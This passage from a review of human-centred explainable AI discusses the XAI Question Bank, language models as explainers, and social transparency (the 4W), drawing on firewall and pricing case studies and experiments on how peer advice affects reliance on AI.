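Liao and colleagues had left general usability needs out of the bank because existing guidelines did not tell designers how to meet them. Sipos and colleagues objected that a need should count whether or not designers can meet it. They are right if the bank is meant to describe what users want to know. But the bank is also a tool for choosing explanation methods, and adding questions that a label or a manual could answer makes it less useful for that. Sipos and colleagues also found some of the original questions hard to tell apart. The same remark often matched both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" They wrote definitions for every question but had not yet tested them on anyone outside the team.

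In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied people whom an AI's decisions might affect. The 24 participants, who knew little about AI, included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each considered either an algorithm that predicted job-seekers' chances of employment or a wristband that detected falls, and had to vote on whether to adopt it. They asked a researcher whatever they liked for 15 minutes, then continued for another 15 in which they could also consult a shortened version of the question bank.

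About four in ten of the participants' questions were about the system's context or its use in practice, such as why an institution wanted it, who was responsible for it, and how it would affect conversations between counsellors and job-seekers. Schmude and colleagues marked none of these as already in the original bank. People who saw high risks asked more about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. Participants asked many of the technical questions only after receiving the bank, and they copied some from it word for word. A designer who uses the bank as a checklist may therefore record interests that users have only because they saw the checklist.

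The study also tested whether answering people's own questions helps them. Nine participants became more confident in their decision, but most reported no change in how well they understood the system, and more reported a decline than an improvement. These were self-ratings, and most people had rated their understanding highly at the start, so a lower rating may mean that someone had noticed what they didn't know. Even so, the rise in confidence without a matching rise in reported understanding raises a concern about over-trust.

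Several participants wanted to know what other people thought of the system. One asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Schmude and colleagues considered this a normal way to share the work of understanding, but warned that people could rely too much on those they asked. Their extended list, the XAI Novice Question Bank, includes a question about other people's opinions, which supports the need for social explanations more firmly than the 2020 interviews did.

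### Language models as explainers and as the thing explained

According to Sipos and colleagues, Nguyen and others extended the bank for a conversational agent in 2022, adding paraphrases of its questions and looking for methods to answer them. Large language models make it easier to let users ask questions in their own words, because they can handle unfamiliar wording without a list of paraphrases. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) proposes an agent that uses a language model and other tools to tailor explanations to each user.

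*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a planning system in which one language-model component suggests questions about a plan and another classifies the questions users ask. The researchers checked 100 questions, and the classifier had identified both the type and the subject correctly in 91. Users chose 61.7% of their 1,679 questions from the suggestions, so here too a ready-made list strongly influenced what people asked, or at least how they worded it.

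Fluent answers bring back the problem of over-trust. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) discusses an experiment in which 306 people judged loan applications with a language-model assistant, a rule-based assistant, or a static dashboard. The language-model assistant could draw on several explanation methods, including a What if tool. It increased engagement and reported trust, but higher trust doesn't show that people got better at rejecting wrong answers.

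The bank is harder to apply when the language model is itself the system being explained. Liao and colleagues had limited their 2021 table to standard models that give users a prediction or recommendation. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that simplified stand-ins such as LIME become brittle as a model's internal representations grow more complex, and that methods useful for debugging don't automatically work as explanations for users. A model's own account of its reasons may also be unfaithful, which leaves the table's Why row without a dependable method. What if questions are easier to test, because a user can change the prompt and run it again. But a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the user would have to run both versions repeatedly to tell whether the change made the difference.

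## Social transparency: showing what other people did with the AI's advice

Social transparency means showing a user what her colleagues did with the same advice from an AI, which none of the methods in the question bank provides. Next to the AI's recommendation, she sees who has dealt with similar recommendations before, what they did, when, and why. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) call these four items the 4W in *Expanding Explainability*. The paper came out as a preprint on 12 January 2021, four months before CHI hosted both the paper and the first HCXAI workshop. Three of its five authors, Ehsan, Liao and Riedl, also helped organise the workshop.

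### Where the idea came from

One starting point was Liao's interviews with designers, which had already suggested "social explanations". The other was a scenario in Ehsan and Riedl's 2020 paper, in which an IT architect buys virtual machines, the rented computers that run a company's online services. Buying too little capacity may crash the services, and buying too much wastes money. An AI recommends a size and justifies it with data on past usage. But the architect answers to several teams that depend on the machines, and Ehsan and Riedl asked whether usage data alone would give her the confidence to accept the recommendation. They suggested adding "social signals", such as upvotes from those teams.

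The idea of making other people's activity visible is much older than XAI. Thomas Erickson and Wendy Kellogg proposed "social translucence", which means building cues about other people's presence and activities into software so that users can apply familiar social rules. For example, a shared document can show who else is editing it. In 2012, H. Colleen Stuart and colleagues coined "social transparency" for networks in which people can also observe exchanges they take no part in. They distinguished transparency of identity, content and interaction. On a code-sharing site, for example, a visitor can see who made a change, what it was, and how others responded.

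Ehsan and colleagues borrowed the term "social transparency" for work on helping users make sense of an AI's recommendation and decide what to do with it, whereas earlier researchers mainly wanted to know how visibility affects the way people work together. Stuart and colleagues had also been describing features that were already common, but AI tools had no such features, so someone had to invent them. Software for teams had long displayed who did what and when, and Ehsan and colleagues mainly added why they did it.

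### The firewall tool that analysts ignored

Ehsan describes an early use of social transparency in *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, an article in the magazine The Gradient. A technology company had built an AI tool to help security analysts manage firewalls, which filter network traffic. People forget to close ports, the channels a firewall lets traffic through, and attackers can exploit the ones left open. The tool was accurate and came with technical explanations, but hardly anyone used it. The company hired Ehsan, and the team's director guessed that the tool needed better models or better-worded explanations.

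After interviews, surveys and fieldwork, Ehsan concluded that the real problem was who would be blamed for mistakes. An analyst who followed a wrong recommendation could lose her job, while the AI had no "skin in the game". The analysts had no legitimate way to contest the AI's advice, so they ignored it. They wanted to see what their peers, who faced the same risk, had done with similar recommendations. Once the company added a version of social transparency, Ehsan writes, "engagement shot through the roof", but the article gives no figures.

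The diagnosis is plausible, and it identifies a problem that a more faithful explanation of the model could not have fixed, because knowing how the AI reached its advice doesn't change who gets fired for following it. A record of colleagues' decisions doesn't directly change that either, but an analyst who can point to three colleagues who did the same thing is easier to defend.

### The pricing mock-up

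To work out what such a record should contain, Ehsan and colleagues held four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. The participants, who used AI tools or had some other stake in them, discussed scenarios from cybersecurity, hiring, healthcare and sales. When asked what they would want to know about a tool's other users, they settled on the 4W and coined the name. They also suggested free-text comments for the why, because fixed options would miss the nuances of a decision.

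The researchers then interviewed 29 people at six companies. Fewer than a third were sellers, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare. Each played a salesperson pricing access-management software for a client called Scout Inc. The interviewer showed them a mock-up of a pricing tool, one block at a time.

In the first block, the AI recommended $100 and listed the features behind that price, such as sales quotas and the cost of the product. The participant named a price and rated her confidence in it from 1 to 10. The second block summarised what colleagues had done with the AI's recommendation. More than 65% had rejected it (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024, *Explainable AI Reloaded*). The last three blocks each described one colleague's decision. They showed whether the colleague had accepted the AI's price and whether the sale had gone through, with a comment giving the reason,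 the date, and the colleague's name, photo and job title. One colleague, a director named Jess, had sold at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. The participant then named a price and rated her confidence again.

Of the 29 participants, 26 lowered their price. The mean fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the prices varied, fell from $57.20 to $15.80. Mean confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3, and 24 people reported an increase.

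Participants also ranked the 4W by importance. "What" (mean rank 1.90) and "why" (1.97) almost tied, well ahead of "who" (3.03) and "when" (3.10). People first wanted to know what had happened, then why, if the outcome was interesting. The order stayed the same when they imagined using the 4W in their own fields.

Ehsan and colleagues identified three levels of context from the interviews that the 4W make visible. The technological level is the AI's track record and how people responded to it. A seller who learns that most colleagues rejected the AI's price can adjust how much she trusts the AI. The decision-making level covers the circumstances of particular decisions, including what participants called "crew knowledge", the informal know-how of a team. The seller learns from Jess's comment about budget cuts that the AI may not have taken into account. At the organisational level, the seller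 learns what her company permits and values. Several participants inferred from Jess's discount that they could sell below cost too, or that the company cared about keeping customers.

### Influence or better decisions?

The price changes show that the colleagues' decisions influenced people, but not that anyone chose a better price. The scenario had no correct price, and no control group named a second price without seeing what colleagues had done. The researchers also wrote the discounts into the scenario, so prices might well have gone up if Jess had held out for $120. If Scout would have paid the recommended $100, the average participant gave up about $26.

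The spread of prices may have narrowed because participants learned something relevant to the sale or because they simply copied their colleagues. The interviews contain examples of both. One seller noticed that an earlier discount came from "different circumstances" and argued for moving a growing customer closer to the more profitable price. A designer said that the director's discounts gave people "permission to do the same". To tell learning from copying, researchers would have to include colleagues who were wrong and see whether participants still followed them.

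People can feel surer of a decision simply because others made it too, so higher confidence doesn't show that the decision is better. A security analyst described the comfort of knowing that a colleague had done something similar: "It distributes the risk." That comfort could give an analyst the courage to reject bad advice, but it could also make a shared mistake feel safe.

Ehsan and colleagues had not designed the study to measure an effect, and they asked readers to treat its insights as "formative instead of evaluative". Ehsan and Riedl were less careful in 2024, when they wrote that the study had found that the 4W "helped people calibrate their trust in the AI's performance". Many participants said they had adjusted their trust, but the mock-up had no working AI, so no one could check whether they had adjusted it correctly.

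### Four risks

Participants raised four concerns about using social transparency at work:

- **Privacy and surveillance.** A record of who did what helps auditors, but managers can also use it to watch their staff. Some participants worried that employers would coerce people into sharing information about their performance.
- **Group bias.** People may follow the majority, a senior colleague or a friend. A human-resources manager thought this especially dangerous in hiring.
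- **Information overload.** The mock-up had three comments, but a real tool might collect hundreds, and a doctor in a hurry can't read them all.
- **Weak incentives to contribute.** The person who writes a comment does the work, and someone else benefits. A designer who worked with oncologists said they were too pressed for time to give a system feedback.

Participants suggested replacing names with general profiles, which would protect privacy and might reduce deference to particular people. But many valued knowing who was involved mainly because they could call that person for more details. Most salespeople welcomed full visibility, while many people from healthcare and government services had reservations.

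Old entries can also be misleading. When a company updates its model, coworkers' reasons for rejecting the previous version's advice may no longer apply, so Ehsan and colleagues recommended flagging such updates.

### Is it an explanation?

A sceptic could say that this is useful decision support but not an explanation of the AI. Jess's comment explains why Jess sold at a loss, but not why the AI recommended $100. The AI would have recommended the same price even if Jess had never worked there.

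Ehsan and colleagues start their reply by defining an explanation as an answer to a why-question, as Miller and others do. The seller is asking why she should accept or trust the recommendation, and the answer may lie partly outside the model. They add that the system to be explained is a "human-AI assemblage", meaning the AI together with the people who use it. On this view, her colleagues' decisions are part of what needs explaining.

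The reply is right that there are two questions. Only an account of the model can answer "Why did the model produce $100?", but Jess's comment helps answer "Why should I charge $100?", which is about the sale. The definition alone is too broad, though, because a newspaper report on the client's finances would also help answer the second question, and nobody would call that explainable AI. The idea of an assemblage narrows the definition by requiring the information to concern how people have used this AI. Readers can also learn about the model itself from some comments. If several sellers write that they rejected a price because the AI ignored budget cuts, its inputs probably leave out that information.

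The distinction matters most when the model is closed to inspection. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl recommend social transparency for large language models partly because it requires no access to the model's workings. That is an advantage for a seller, but someone refused a loan learns nothing about the model's reasons from a list of loan officers who agreed with it. A bank that called such a list an explanation would be misusing the word. Ehsan and colleagues suggest keeping the technical and social parts separate on the screen, because participants wanted to know "how and where to place the trust". This separation also reduces the danger of passing off one as the other.

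### Two tools in use

In *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023) placed the 4W within a larger framework. They took the term "sociotechnical gap" from Mark Ackerman, who used it for the divide between what people need socially and what technology can support. Ackerman argued that designers can't close the gap for good because social needs keep changing, but that they can understand it. The framework divides the task of understanding it into six topics. Three are technical (data, model and explanations) and three are social (trust, values, and whether users can act on an explanation). Each topic has starter questions, and some of those on explanations come from the XAI Question Bank. The 4W are a partial fix that connects the technical and social sides.

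The paper also reports what happened when two companies added the 4W to real tools. One company, which the paper calls SecureCorp, had spent $10 million on a firewall tool called Atlas. This is probably the tool in Ehsan's earlier story, because the details match closely. Atlas was 92% accurate, but only about 2% of the intended users engaged with it. The analysts all knew about Julie, a colleague the company had fired after she followed a mistaken recommendation to close some ports. The new version displayed the 4W beside each explanation. To protect privacy, the analysts chose to show colleagues' years of experience instead of names. Within a month engagement was 93%, and it averaged 94% over the next four months.

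Other changes besides the 4W may have contributed to the rise. SecureCorp renegotiated liability with the vendor that supplied the model, which reduced the burden on analysts, and it revised its training. If fear of blame had kept analysts from engaging with the AI, the new liability terms might account for much of the increase. Engagement is also a poor measure of decision quality. An analyst who accepted every recommendation from a model with 92% accuracy would be fully engaged but wrong about 8% of the time.

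The second tool, Kuro, recommended prices to a company's sellers. It was 90% accurate and displayed the top three features behind each price, but only 10% of sellers used it. Before changing the software, the researchers asked sellers to record in a shared spreadsheet whether they had accepted Kuro's price in borderline cases, and to explain why in about the length of a tweet. The sheet had over 400 entries within a week, and sellers began adding "+1" votes to useful comments, like the upvotes in the cloud-purchasing scenario. Engagement rose to 42%, then to 87% after the company built the 4W into Kuro.

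These entries are the best available answer to the worry about incentives, since busy sellers left their usual software to write them. But a week is a short time, and asking sellers to record their responses may itself have raised engagement, because they had to look at a recommendation to respond to it. As at SecureCorp, there was no comparison group, and the paper doesn't report whether sales improved.

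*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticises the framework on different grounds. It grants that mapping the gap may help to organise the tensions between social and technical needs, but it considers the project of explaining opaque models paradoxical and sees the framework as a reform that leaves the paradox in place. It also argues that experts who approve an unfaithful explanation only create "expert-endorsed misinformation". That argument would apply to a colleague's comment that vouched for the AI's stated reasons, but less so to a comment like Jess's, which gives the reason for her own decision.

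### Controlled experiments

A limited search up to 2026 found no controlled experiment on the full 4W, but two projects have tested related kinds of social information. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three randomised experiments in which crowd workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. All the workers saw an AI's answer, and some also saw another person's.

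In the first experiment, with 428 people, those who always saw a peer's opinion followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their accuracy did not change significantly. They took longer and felt more confident in their correct answers. The second experiment, with 516 people, had similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

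Lu and colleagues traced the lack of improvement largely to peers who disagreed with the AI when it was right. Suppose the AI is right on 80 reviews out of 100 and the peer on 70, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 38 reviews, and the AI will be right on 24 of those. Disagreement is a reason to look again, but someone who always sided with the peer would do worse than someone who ignored the peer. To benefit from the disagreement, people need to recognise the other 14 cases, where the peer is right, and a comment explaining the peer's answer might help them do so. The peers in these experiments gave no reasons, although Ehsan's participants had ranked the "why" almost level with the "what".

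In the third experiment, 336 people worked on the same kind of task, and some could request a second opinion from a peer. Those who requested one relied less on the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the peers agreed with the AI fairly often. This fits a suggestion from the 2021 interviews that a tool should keep colleagues' decisions available without displaying them all the time.

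In *The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction*, Alsobay (2024) tested conversations with peers and summaries of peers' decisions, which resemble the second block of the pricing mock-up. On average, neither directly changed people's trust in the algorithm, but both changed how much explanations and feedback affected that trust. Alsobay detected no effect of either on how well people used the algorithm's advice.

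Neither project recreated the conditions that made the firewall analysts want a record. Crowd workers judging film reviews don't risk their jobs, and strangers' opinions don't give them crew knowledge. In 2020, Ehsan and Riedl outlined a closer test using the cloud-purchasing scenario. One group would see only the technical explanation, the other would also see social signals, and the researchers would compare how confident each group felt about acting on the recommendation. The 2021 study did not run this experiment, and comparing confidence alone would not have been enough. The test would also need recommendations whose correctness the researchers knew, and examples of colleagues who had made the wrong choice.
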